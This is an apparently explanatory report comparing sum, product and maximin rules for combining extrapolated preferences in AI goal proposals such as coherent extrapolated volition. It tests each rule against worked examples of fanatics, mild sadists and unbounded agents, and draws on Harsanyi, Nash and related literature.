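# Utility monsters, fanatics and sadists under sum, product and maximin rules for combining extrapolated preferences

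## The three rules and the agents that trouble them

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what many people want into one ranking of outcomes for the group. Scholars have worked on it at least since the Marquis de Condorcet wrote about voting in 1785, and economists and philosophers still treat it mainly as a question about elections, public policy and justice. It also arises in some proposals for advanced artificial intelligence, in which an AI system would work out what each person would want after learning more and reflecting for longer, then combine the results into a single goal.

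A method of combining preferences may work well when people's wishes are about equally strong but go wrong when a few people are very different from the rest. One person might care so much about a single cause that everyone else's wishes count for almost nothing in comparison. Another might never have enough, and a third might want other people to suffer. Philosophers have mostly used such characters to argue against utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being. But there are other ways to combine preferences, such as multiplying people's gains or raising the position of whoever is worst off, and these do not obviously do better.

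### Utility functions

A utility function represents one agent's preferences over outcomes, and over gambles between outcomes, by giving each outcome a number. If Ann prefers C to B and B to A, the ordering alone does not show whether B is nearly as good as C or barely better than A. To find out, we can give A the number 0 and C the number 1, and find the gamble between A and C that Ann considers exactly as good as getting B for certain. If that gamble has a 70 percent chance of C and a 30 percent chance of A, then B gets the number 0.7. As long as Ann's preferences meet certain consistency conditions (the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms), the same procedure gives every outcome a number, and Ann always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

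The choice of 0 for A and 1 for C was arbitrary. If we had assigned 20 to A and 520 to C, B would have been at 370, and the predicted choices would have been the same. In general, if U represents Ann's preferences, so does aU + b, for any positive number a and any number b. The constant b moves the zero point and a changes the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences stay the same, so B lies 70 percent of the way from A to C on every version of Ann's scale.

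This makes people's preferences harder to combine. If Ann's utility is 5 and Bob's is 3, it does not follow that Ann is better off or that she wants anything more strongly than Bob does. We can say that Bob wants the last seat on the bus more than Ann does only if some fact outside their utility functions determines how many units of Ann's utility equal one unit of Bob's.

### Extrapolated preferences and CEV

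The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward as the goal for a future superintelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) defines a person's "volition" as what they would want under better conditions, which may differ from what they actually decide. In its running example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He would have asked for box B if he "knew more". "Knew more" is the first of four clauses describing how the AI should extrapolate.

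The second clause is "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see and prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. The third clause asks what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, but this is a rationalization and he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

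The last clause, "had grown up farther together", refers to how people change one another. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people kinder. He does not want the AI to extrapolate the person Fred would become by making all his decisions alone in a padded cell.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes extrapolating an individual somewhat differently, as adding knowledge, consideration of arguments, and self-knowledge, with some self-control. It also presents CEV as a target only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on something very complicated, and so as unsuitable for a first attempt.

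All of this concerns one person at a time. The word "coherent" refers to combining different people's extrapolated wishes. The AI should act where those wishes agree and hold back where they do not. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want protection from an AI that turns people into paperclips but not agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should provide the protection and leave the toppings alone. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) read CEV as a form of "social alignment" (aligning an AI with society's goals and not only its operator's) and use economics to reach a similar position. Since a large group will rarely agree on a complete ranking, they would hold AI systems to the partial ranking the group does agree on.

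CEV never depended on unanimity, and Yudkowsky writes that coherence is no simple majority vote either. A minor, muddled preference (one that contradicts itself) held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent. He also wants it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about. In Arbital's appealing example, most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. But weighing preferences by strength helps any strongly motivated minority, whatever its cause, unless extrapolation has already changed its members' minds.

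Yudkowsky's definition of coherence lists what raises and lowers it but gives no formula for weighing these factors. Anyone building CEV would need such a formula or an equivalent. The three rules below are the standard candidates from economics and ethics, though none is part of CEV's definition.

### Adding, multiplying and raising the lowest

In a group of n people, u₁ is the first person's utility in some outcome, u₂ is the second person's, and so on up to uₙ.

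| Rule | Choose the outcome with the largest | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | a common unit |
| Product | (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ) | a baseline d₁, d₂, …, dₙ |
| Maximin | lowest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ | comparable levels |

The sum rule is utilitarianism applied to these numbers. The product rule comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, and economists call the quantity it maximizes Nash welfare. Each d is a person's utility at the baseline, also called the disagreement point, which in bargaining is what people get if the talks fail. The rule considers only outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline, because the product of two losses is positive and would otherwise count as an improvement. The maximin rule is inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to basic goods such as income and liberties, not to utility. If outcomes tie for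 the worst-off person, the usual refinement compares the second worst off, and so on.

These rules appeal to AI developers. Korinek and Balwit, who describe the sum and maximin versions, point out that maximizing a utility function is already central to training AI systems, so a function that represents a whole society fits easily into existing practice. They add that a bad function will do harm even if the people who impose it mean well.

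The three rules can select different outcomes in the same game. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both go to Bach, the first person gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both go to Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they go to different concerts, both get 0, which is the baseline. The sum rule selects Bach, with a total of 5 against 4. Maximin selects Stravinsky, where the lower utility is 2 rather than 1. Under the product rule, the two concerts tie at 4, and a fair coin toss between them does better, with expected utilities of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5.

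Multiplying the second person's numbers by ten changes only the arbitrary unit, not that person's preferences, but it reverses the result under two of the three rules. (This variation is not in the paper.) Bach now gives 4 and 10, and Stravinsky gives 2 and 20. The sum rule switches to Stravinsky, with 22 against 14, and maximin switches to Bach, with a lowest utility of 4 against 2. The product rule still selects the coin toss, at 45 against 40 for either concert.

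The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* names the kinds of information that would prevent this. A unit comparison relates the sizes of different people's gains or losses, for example that moving from Bach to Stravinsky benefits the second person half as much as it harms the first. A level comparison relates how well off people are, such as that one person is worse off at Bach than another is at Stravinsky.

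The sum rule needs only unit comparisons. Adding 100 to Ann's utility in every outcome raises every total by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But multiplying her utilities by 100 can change the ranking, because her gains and losses then count a hundred times as much.

Maximin needs level comparisons, because otherwise there is no way to identify the worst-off person. On paper this is a modest requirement. As Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain, anyone may stretch or squeeze the whole scale of utilities, however unevenly, and the maximin ranking will survive as long as the same increasing transformation applies to everybody. But the requirement is less modest for utility functions that come from preferences over gambles. Each person's scale then has just two free constants, a and b, and knowing which level of Ann's matches which level of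 Bob's at two different points is enough to fix Bob's constants relative to Ann's. Whoever can compare such levels everywhere can therefore compare units as well. (Some authors apply maximin to gains over a baseline instead of to utilities, and Stastny and colleagues give both versions. The version with gains requires a baseline and a common unit.)

The product rule does not require comparing people's units or zero points. If Ann's unit shrinks by a factor of ten, her gain over the baseline becomes ten times as large in every outcome. Every product also becomes ten times as large, so the ranking of outcomes does not change. If her zero point moves, her baseline utility moves with it, so her gain stays the same.

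The product rule escapes a well-known impossibility result, which Blackorby and Bossert set out and which descends from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. The result is that no ranking can treat people impartially, prefer any outcome in which everybody is better off, and use no comparisons of utility between people. It covers only rankings that compare two outcomes by people's utilities in those outcomes alone. The product rule also uses a baseline, d, and a different baseline can reverse its ranking of the same two outcomes. The choice of d supplies the information that the other rules get from comparisons between people.

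Sometimes the situation supplies a baseline, as when two people will go home with nothing if they cannot agree. For a whole society it usually does not, so somebody has to stipulate one. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, assume an "origin", an outcome that is among the worst possible for every individual. No one's gain can then be negative, but this is an assumption about what people want, and a substantial one when some people want others to do badly.

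### Utility monsters, fanatics and sadists

Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an objection to utilitarianism. He imagined beings who gain "enormously greater sums of utility" from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Each sacrifice raises total utility, so a consistent utilitarian seems bound to let such a being take everything, including people's lives.

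Nozick's objection is easiest to picture if utility means pleasure, because the monster is then a creature with extraordinarily deep enjoyments. It is less clear what the monster would be if utility represents preferences. Two people's utility functions alone don't show which of them wants something more, so nobody counts as a monster without an exchange rate between the functions, and a different rate may pick out a different monster or none. The problem still seems real, since the sum rule needs some rate, and under any given rate there may be people whose stakes are far larger than everyone else's. In a wider sense, a utility monster is an agent that gains so much from resources or from others' sacrifices that the rule in use gives it nearly everything.

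Agents can cause trouble in several distinct ways. An intense agent has finite but very large stakes on whatever common scale the rule uses. The main example here is the fanatic, which values one goal so highly that it would give up almost anything else for it. Some of this fanaticism is visible in the agent's own choices, without comparing it to anyone else. Suppose Fred would give up a comfortable life for a one-in-a-thousand chance that his cause wins, knowing that he will probably end up with neither. Measured from ending up with neither, victory is then worth more than a thousand times as much to him as comfort, and changing the zero or unit of his utility scale doesn't alter that ratio. It still doesn't follow that victory is worth more to Fred than an ordinary life is to Ann, because he may just care very little about comfort.

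An unbounded agent has a utility function with no ceiling, so for any number, some possible outcome has a higher utility. Unlike intensity, this is a fact about the agent's own preferences, and no rescaling removes it. An unbounded agent doesn't have to be intense. A collector might gain only a millionth of a unit of utility from each extra star it controls, while everyone else's utility stops at 1. With enough stars, the collector's stake would still exceed all of theirs combined. A utility function with no floor causes a similar difficulty, because things can get worse for the agent without limit.

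A sadist wants others harmed for its own sake. Yudkowsky's word is "spoilant", which appears in a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023 in response to a criticism by Thomas Cederborg. The note specifies agents who want to invert other agents' utility functions "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic". This excludes someone who threatens harm to get a better deal and would be content never to carry out the threat. The term is a little broader than "sadist", since it includes agents with other aims that happen to minimize what everyone else values. Sadistic preferences may be strong or weak, bounded or unbounded. Even a mild wish to see someone humiliated counts, though such wishes would do damage only if many people shared them.

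In the theory of decisions under risk, philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean preferring a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to a certainty of something good. This report calls this probability fanaticism to distinguish it from the behavior of the fanatic. It describes how an agent or a moral theory handles small probabilities, and the payoff can be anything, including the happiness of strangers. A fanatic may refuse long odds. If Fred's cause is worth exactly a thousand times as much to him as comfort, he will choose certain comfort over a one-in-a-million chance of achieving his cause. Probability fanaticism is linked instead to unbounded utility. If an agent maximizes expected utility and its utility has no upper limit, then for any sure thing and any chance, however small, there is a prize large enough that the agent will take the chance.

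### Two examples

Two invented cases with simple numbers allow a direct comparison of the rules. The first has ten people, one of them a fanatic. With probability p the future goes the fanatic's way, which is worth M to the fanatic and 0 to each of the nine others. Otherwise it goes the others' way, which is worth 1 to each of them and 0 to the fanatic. The fanatic's expected utility is pM, and each of the others has 1 − p. Each rule selects a value of p from 0 to 1. If everyone's utility rises in proportion to their share of resources, p can also represent the fanatic's share. A convenient baseline for the product rule is 0 for everybody, as if failure to agree meant that nobody got any future they wanted.

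M is the weight of the fanatic's stake, measured in units of an ordinary person's stake. If M is 1, the fanatic is an ordinary person who disagrees with the other nine. If M is a million, the fanatic is Nozick's utility monster. Since only two futures are possible, the fanatic's preferences are the same for every positive M, and changing M changes only how much they count relative to the others' preferences.

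The second example has one victim and a million spectators who enjoy seeing the victim harmed. The amount of harm, t, ranges from 0 for none to 1 for the maximum. The victim's utility is 1 − 500t, and each spectator's is 1 + 0.001t. With no harm, everyone has a utility of 1. At the maximum, the victim has −499 and each spectator has 1.001. The sadistic preferences that cause the trouble are very common but weak, since each spectator can gain only a thousandth of a unit. Everyone's utility is bounded. A rule has to select t, and applying the product rule also requires deciding whether to measure gains from the harmless outcome or from a worse one.

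## The sum rule and the most intense agents

Under the sum rule, a line of arithmetic solves each of the two invented examples. In the first, the fanatic contributes pM and the nine others together contribute 9(1 − p), for a total of 9 + (M − 9)p. Raising p increases the total if M is above 9 and reduces it if M is below 9, so a fanatic with an M of 8 gets nothing and one with an M of 10 gets everything. When M is 10, the nine others lose the whole future they wanted, and the total is 10 rather than the 9 it would be if they got that future.

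The result is all or nothing because everyone's utility changes in proportion to p, as it must when p is a probability. If p is a share of resources, extra resources may matter less to people who already have a lot. Suppose the fanatic's utility is M√p and each other person's is √(1 − p). The total is then largest at p = M²/(M² + 81). That gives the fanatic about 1 percent when M is 1, half when M is 9 and 99 percent when M is 90. The others always keep something, though less than a hundredth of a percent when M is 1,000.

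The threshold of 9 equals the number of other people. In a world of eight billion, a lone fanatic would need a stake about eight billion times the ordinary one. Fanatics who share a cause each need a much smaller stake. If they make up 1 percent of the population, they win once each has a stake more than 99 times the ordinary one.

In the second example, the victim loses 500t and the million spectators together gain 1,000t. The total rises by 500t, so the sum rule selects t = 1 and leaves the victim at −499. Any crowd of more than half a million would produce the same result.

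So one very intense agent can win under the sum rule, and so can a large crowd of people who are only mildly sadistic. Derek Parfit (1986) makes a similar point about population size in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. He describes an outcome called Z, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living and contain little except "muzak and potatoes". He calls Z "another Utility Monster" because its huge total comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of any one life. Parfit's case involves creating extra people, whereas the spectators already exist, but in both cases many tiny amounts add up to more than a few people's large losses.

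### Harsanyi's theorem

By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had given up on adding utilities. John Harsanyi acknowledged at the start of his 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that the "naïve" sum had not survived their criticism. But he then proved a theorem that derives a sum from conditions that don't mention adding.

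*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) gives a modern statement of Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the group's preferences, which here are the ones the AI acts on, do too. It also assumes a condition called Strong Pareto. If everyone considers gamble A at least as good as gamble B, so does the group, and if at least one person also strictly prefers A, the group strictly prefers it. It follows that the group's utility is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, plus a constant, where each u is one person's utility and every weight w is positive.

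Strong Pareto implies that the group is indifferent between two outcomes whenever everybody in it is, so the group's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities in those outcomes. The group also maximizes expected utility, so its utility for the toss must be halfway between its utilities for the two outcomes. With a biased coin, the halfway points become averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant, meets this requirement for every pair of outcomes and every coin.

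Other rules have problems even with ordinary choices. Suppose outcome X gives Ann 1 and Bob 0, Y gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, and Z gives each of them 0.4. An AI that applies maximin to outcomes ranks Z above both X and Y. If it also maximizes expected utility, it must rank Z above a coin toss between X and Y. But the toss gives Ann and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each, so both would rather have the toss than Z. The AI could instead apply maximin to expected utilities and choose the toss. It would then prefer the toss to either of its possible results, which an expected-utility maximizer never does. The product rule did the same when it selected a coin toss over either concert.

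*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the theorem to argue that people who reject adding utilities because of utility monsters had "better learn to like it", because any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for every person. One commenter objected that each approach has its own way of failing and asked how likely and how bad each failure would be. This seems the right question. In the example with Ann and Bob, ignoring their unanimous preference leaves each of them 0.1 worse off, while the sum rule can take everything from nine people. The post's author replied that an exception for unanimous cases would clearly improve an AI that didn't add utilities, but that the improved AI would still violate the expected-utility axioms.

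That matters only if the AI has to satisfy those axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not satisfy them. It also rejects the common assumption that an AI serving many people should maximize their combined preferences, and proposes that the people affected negotiate standards for each system's role. Another commenter on the LessWrong post gave a case in which fairness conflicts with the axioms. One agent wants 90 percent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants 90 percent turned into staples, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning if they fought. Both do better with a coin toss than with fighting. But if the AI chooses one goal outright, the other agent does worse than it would have by fighting. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than fighting would therefore has to prefer the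 toss to both of its results.

Strong Pareto is open to doubt as well. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* reports an argument that people are entitled to their tastes but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. Two people might both favor a bet only because each wrongly expects to win it. This is less of a problem for extrapolated preferences, since everyone would know more, and the LessWrong post makes much the same reply. The post concedes that the theorem assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. If either could change, people would have a reason to create, destroy or alter others to change the total.

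Harsanyi wanted to leave malicious preferences out of the sum, but his theorem's conditions do not exclude them, so the spectators' enjoyment counts like any other preference.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem establishes that there are weights but does not determine what they should be. Greaves explains that because individual utilities have no common unit, Harsanyi's result could support at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, the group's ranking stays the same. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) count this among the main objections to reading the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. They credit it to the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that nobody can fix the weights independently of the utility functions they apply to.

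In the fanatic example, suppose the fanatic's utility has weight w and everyone else's has weight 1. The AI compares wM with 9. If M is a million and w is 1, the fanatic gets everything. If w is one millionth, the fanatic counts as an ordinary person and gets nothing. Both weights satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. In the comments on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, its author uses this freedom to suggest multiplying a utility monster's utility by a number small enough to stop it from acting as a monster. This keeps the monster from dominating the sum, but only because someone has decided beforehand how much the monster should count.

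Harsanyi's second argument gives everyone equal weight, but it requires an exchange rate between people's utilities from the start. He imagined an observer who ranks societies while believing that they have an equal chance of being any member. In the fanatic example, the observer would have a one-in-ten chance of being the fanatic, and would choose the p that maximizes (pM + 9(1 − p))/10, which is the sum rule with equal weights. To set M, the exchange rate, the observer must first judge how being a fanatic whose cause wins compares with being one of the nine in the future they want.

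A utility monster could appear or disappear with a choice of unit, which may seem odd. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes a passage in which the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that we could never discover the difference if it was more susceptible in the same proportion "in all directions". Jevons was writing about feelings and allowed that the difference might be real, so on this view a monster might live among us without anyone being able to tell.

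Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, was more optimistic. If we have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, we try to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, and we seem to understand what we are trying to find out. Harsanyi supposed that the same psychological laws govern everyone, and that people's utilities differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If we knew those laws and a person's characteristics, we could work out that person's utility in any situation. We know little about them, so we will make mistakes, but our comparisons still have meaning. He allowed that some cases are harder. When people claim to get great enjoyment from very esoteric abstract art, an outsider may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves. A fanatic's devotion to an unusual cause looks more like this case than the Mozart one.

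Whether an agent is a utility monster depends on what utilities measure. If they measure something psychological, such as how strongly a person feels, being a monster is a fact about the agent, though perhaps a very hard one to establish. If they represent only choices between gambles, whoever chooses the unit decides whether there is a monster. Karni and Weymark openly treat their choice of a common scale from 0 to 1 as an ethical judgment. On that scale M would be 1. An AI with access to people's brains might settle many psychological questions, but its builders would still have to decide which psychological quantity should count.

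### Strength in CEV

Yudkowsky's 2004 description of CEV refers to psychological quantities. He writes that coherence increases as people support their wishes with "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". If coherence were a simple total, the strongly motivated 10 percent in his example would outweigh the muddled 60 percent once they cared, on average, more than six times as much.

A fanatic would do well by these standards. Fanatics usually have strong emotions and settled views, and an agent with one overriding goal has fewer opportunities to contradict itself than one with many competing wishes. The only factor clearly against the fanatic is the number of people who disagree.

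The rules about what the AI may do with a coherent wish offer some protection. Yudkowsky requires more consensus to steer humanity into a narrower future, and less to prevent something narrow. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He would not have the AI fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he would probably have it stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A fanatic who wants the whole future devoted to one cause is asking for a very narrow outcome, so the nine others should find it relatively easy to object.

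A simple version of this idea shows how far it might go. Suppose we keep the sum rule but count every loss from the harmless outcome k times as heavily as a gain. The victim's loss is then 500kt against a combined gain of 1,000t, and any k above 2 prevents the harm. But if k is 10, a crowd of more than five million brings it back. A fixed multiplier raises the number of sadists required without removing the problem. (Yudkowsky gives no such multiplier, and his rules might work quite differently.)

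It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky would keep these rules. Later in the same essay, he reclassifies them as possible features of a pleasant future society that the AI's initial procedure might not include. He worries that a procedure requiring compromise would be very hard to change, even if people came to want something better, and suggests that a strong enough win should be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. That would make the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it would also make it more important to prevent an intense minority from achieving such a win.

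### Unbounded utility

The sum rule has a best outcome in both examples, but it may not have one if an agent's utility has no upper bound.

Suppose a collector gains one unit of utility from each star it controls, without limit, and an AI can choose any project from an endless list. The kth project gives the collector 3ᵏ stars with probability 1/2ᵏ and nothing otherwise. Any of these projects would use up everything that nine ordinary people want, reducing their combined utility by 9 units. The collector's expected gain from the kth project is 3ᵏ/2ᵏ, or 1.5ᵏ, units. This is about 7.6 for the fifth project and 11.4 for the sixth, so the sum rule favors sacrificing the nine people for any project from the sixth onward.

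But the sixth project isn't the best either, because the seventh has an expected total 50% larger. The list continues this way without end, so whichever project the AI chooses, there is a better one. By the twentieth, the expected total is over 3,300, although the chance of success is less than one in a million. The further down the list the AI goes, the more likely it becomes that the nine people will lose everything and the collector will gain nothing. This is probability fanaticism, which arises when payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

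The problem gets worse if a single gamble combines all the prizes, with a half chance of 3 stars, a quarter chance of 9, an eighth chance of 27 and so on. The expected number of stars is infinite. It is also infinite for a plan with only a 1 percent chance of leading to that gamble, so the sum rule doesn't rank a plan with a 99 percent chance any higher. If a second agent loses a unit for every star the collector gains, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

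Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help here, at least in the version Karni and Weymark state, which assumes a finite number of possible outcomes, so that every utility function has a highest and a lowest value. A finite supply of stars would have the same effect, because the list of projects would be finite. The AI would then have a best option, but that option might still be very unlikely to succeed.

### Defending the sum rule

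Some utilitarians reply that the monster ought to win. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell imagines a being that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment of a very long life. Unowned resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of agony. Chappell thinks we should give it all of them, and it is hard to disagree. He also considers taking resources from people who already have them, even if they die as a result, and finds this less obviously right but still defensible. If so, it is not absurd for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's.

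But the being's claim is compelling because it is in agony. The fanatic in the first example may be comfortable and want only for its cause to win, perhaps after its own death. We can accept Chappell's verdict without thinking that a very strong wish has the same claim on us as great suffering. Chappell suggests that Nozick's monster may bother us because we give more weight to benefits for people who are badly off. That priority counts against the sum rule in the spectator example, where the victim ends up by far the worst off and a million people who were already doing fine gain almost nothing.

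Parfit gave a different reply to Nozick. The monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's for everyone's resources to do the most good in its hands. He argued that we cannot imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way", and so cannot use it to test a moral principle. Chappell adds that there may be a limit to how well a life can go. It would seem foolish to give up fifty more good years for a 50% chance of a hundred and a 50% chance of immediate death, which suggests that the second fifty years add less than the first.

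This has some force as a defense of utilitarianism, but much less as a defense of an AI that adds up preferences. Fred, who would give up a comfortable life for a tiny chance that his cause wins, is easy to imagine, and he needn't enjoy anything a million times as much as other people do. A million people who each slightly enjoy watching someone suffer are even easier to imagine. The AI would also act on whatever numbers its procedure produced, even if nobody could imagine the life they represented. And Parfit thought his own monster, Z, the vast population with muzak and potatoes, was perfectly imaginable. He added that it doesn't matter if we could never create Z, because a principle that ranks Z best would still be implausible.

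The remaining defense is that extrapolated humans would not be like this. In the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one participant was willing to let an AI make some agents worse off if they refused all compromise or wanted destructive conflict with others, but thought that people who had time to reflect, grow and learn would not be like that. This is a prediction about human psychology, and nobody in the thread offers evidence for it. It would also have to hold for nearly everyone. Under the sum rule, the whole future can be decided by one percent of people if they share a cause and each has a stake a hundred times the ordinary one, and the spectators need only a thousandth of a unit each.

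## The product rule and agents who are never satisfied

Unlike the sum rule, the product rule needs no exchange rate between people's utilities. This protects the nine ordinary people in the first example from a fanatic with any value of M, but an unusual agent can still end up with most of the resources in another way.

### Nash's axioms

In 1950 John Nash asked what two people should settle on when both can gain from a deal but they disagree about which deal is best. He listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, then proved that only one formula meets them all. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state the four conditions roughly as follows:

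- Scale invariance: changing the unit or zero point of anyone's utility function does not change the settlement.
- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one person and at least as good for everyone else.
- Symmetry: people with the same utility function and the same baseline get the same utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that people would not have settled on anyway makes no difference.

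The proof for two people starts by moving each person's zero point to the baseline and choosing units so that the outcome with the largest product gives each person exactly 1. No available outcome can then have a total above 2. If one did, a gamble with a small chance of that outcome, and otherwise the outcome (1, 1), would have a product above 1, the maximum. Next, we enlarge the set of options to include every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. The two people are interchangeable in this larger set, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require (1, 1). Removing the added options leaves (1, 1) available, so by the fourth condition it is still the settlement. Scale invariance lets us return to the original units.

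Nash's result selects one outcome for a pair of bargainers. Nakamura and Kaneko used the product as a welfare function, which can rank all the outcomes open to a whole society. They listed several rationality criteria for such a function and proved that the product satisfies them when gains are measured from what they call the "origin".

Bargaining theorists have criticized the fourth condition most. If a person's best possible result is removed, they may reasonably aspire to less, even though nobody expected to settle on that result. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) proposes a weaker condition for cases where the settlement should reflect bargaining power. It adds that if we start from a given welfare function instead, this criticism is no longer persuasive and scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom. An AI that ranks outcomes on everyone's behalf is closer to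 this second situation, but scale invariance is also what stops the fanatic.

### The fanatic's tenth

In the first example, with a baseline of 0 for everybody, the product is pM × (1 − p)⁹. M multiplies the product by the same amount at every p, so it does not affect which p is best. A small increase in p raises the fanatic's gain at a proportional rate of 1/p and lowers each of the nine others' gains at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − p). The product is largest where the fanatic's rate equals the others' combined rate, 1/p = 9/(1 − p), so the best p is 0.1 whether M is 1 or a million. With n others, the best p is 1/(n + 1).

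Under this rule, doubling one person's gain makes up for halving another's, whatever the sizes of the gains. Suppose we raise p from 0.1 to 0.2. The fanatic's gain doubles, but each of the other nine loses a ninth of theirs. Those nine losses alone would cut the product by about 65 percent. With the fanatic's doubled gain included, the product falls by 31 percent.

The result still depends on how many fanatics there are. If k people out of a hundred share the fanatic's cause, the best p is k/100. Fanatics who make up 1 percent of the population therefore get 1 percent, whereas under the sum rule they could take the whole future.

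This is the same result as drawing one person's name at random and letting that person choose the future. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call such a draw the "random dictator" and prove that it coincides with Nash's solution when two parties (moral theories, in their paper) face two options and the baseline is each party's worst available result. They see a drawback in the resemblance. If utilities are linear in resources, the product rule rates giving the fanatic a certain tenth of the resources the same as giving the fanatic a 10 percent chance of everything. The second option carries a 10 percent risk that the nine others lose the whole future they wanted. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to divide their donations between two causes would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin and give everything to one.

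Chappell's immortal being, in constant agony, seemed to have a much stronger claim to unowned resources than a mildly suffering human, but the product rule ignores this difference if it consists only in the size of the being's utilities. The rule protects us from a fanatic who cares intensely about a cause, but only by also ignoring how intensely anyone suffers. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how far we could trust measurements of intensity if we had them.

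### Stakes within one agent's preferences

When the product rule is applied to several issues together, its result does depend on how much more an agent cares about one issue than about others, since changing the unit of the agent's utility doesn't change that comparison.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who divides her belief equally between two moral theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. One theory gives most weight to where the money goes, and the other to not killing. If Jenny applies the product rule to each choice separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, and her expected score under both theories is 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If she considers the choices together, she funds work on extinction risk and lets the two die,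 which scores 9 under both theories.

A fanatic can benefit from this kind of package. Suppose the fanatic cares only about one issue, which makes up a fraction s of what each of the nine others cares about. If the fanatic wins on that issue with probability q, each of the others has a utility of 1 − sq. The product q(1 − sq)⁹ is largest at q = 1/(10s), or at q = 1 if that is above 1. The less the others care about the issue, the more likely the fanatic is to win. The probability is 0.1 when s is 1, as before, 0.2 when s is a half, and 1 when s is a tenth or less. But the others never lose more than a tenth of what they want, because sq is never above 0.1.

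This seems a sensible way to treat someone with an unusual obsession, provided the AI considers the issues together. If it took them one at a time, the fanatic would win only a tenth of the time on an issue that hardly matters to anyone else. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this dependence on how we divide up decisions counts against the rule, because considering every decision at once is impractical and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary.

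### Agents who always want more

The calculation that gives the fanatic a tenth assumes that everyone's utility increases linearly with p. Under the product rule, people who value extra resources less as they acquire more get a smaller share than people who keep valuing them just as much.

Suppose there is one unit of resources to divide. One agent has linear utility, equal to its share, x. Each of n others gets y and has utility yᵃ, where a is between 0 and 1. The smaller a is, the sooner a person has nearly all they want. The baseline is still 0, which here means no resources. The rule maximizes x × (yᵃ)ⁿ, and since x + ny = 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 + na) and y = a/(1 + na). With nine others, this gives the following results.

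| a | Linear agent's share | Each other person's share | Each other person's loss of utility compared with an equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.091 | 4.7 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 6.2 percent |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.009 | 2.4 percent |

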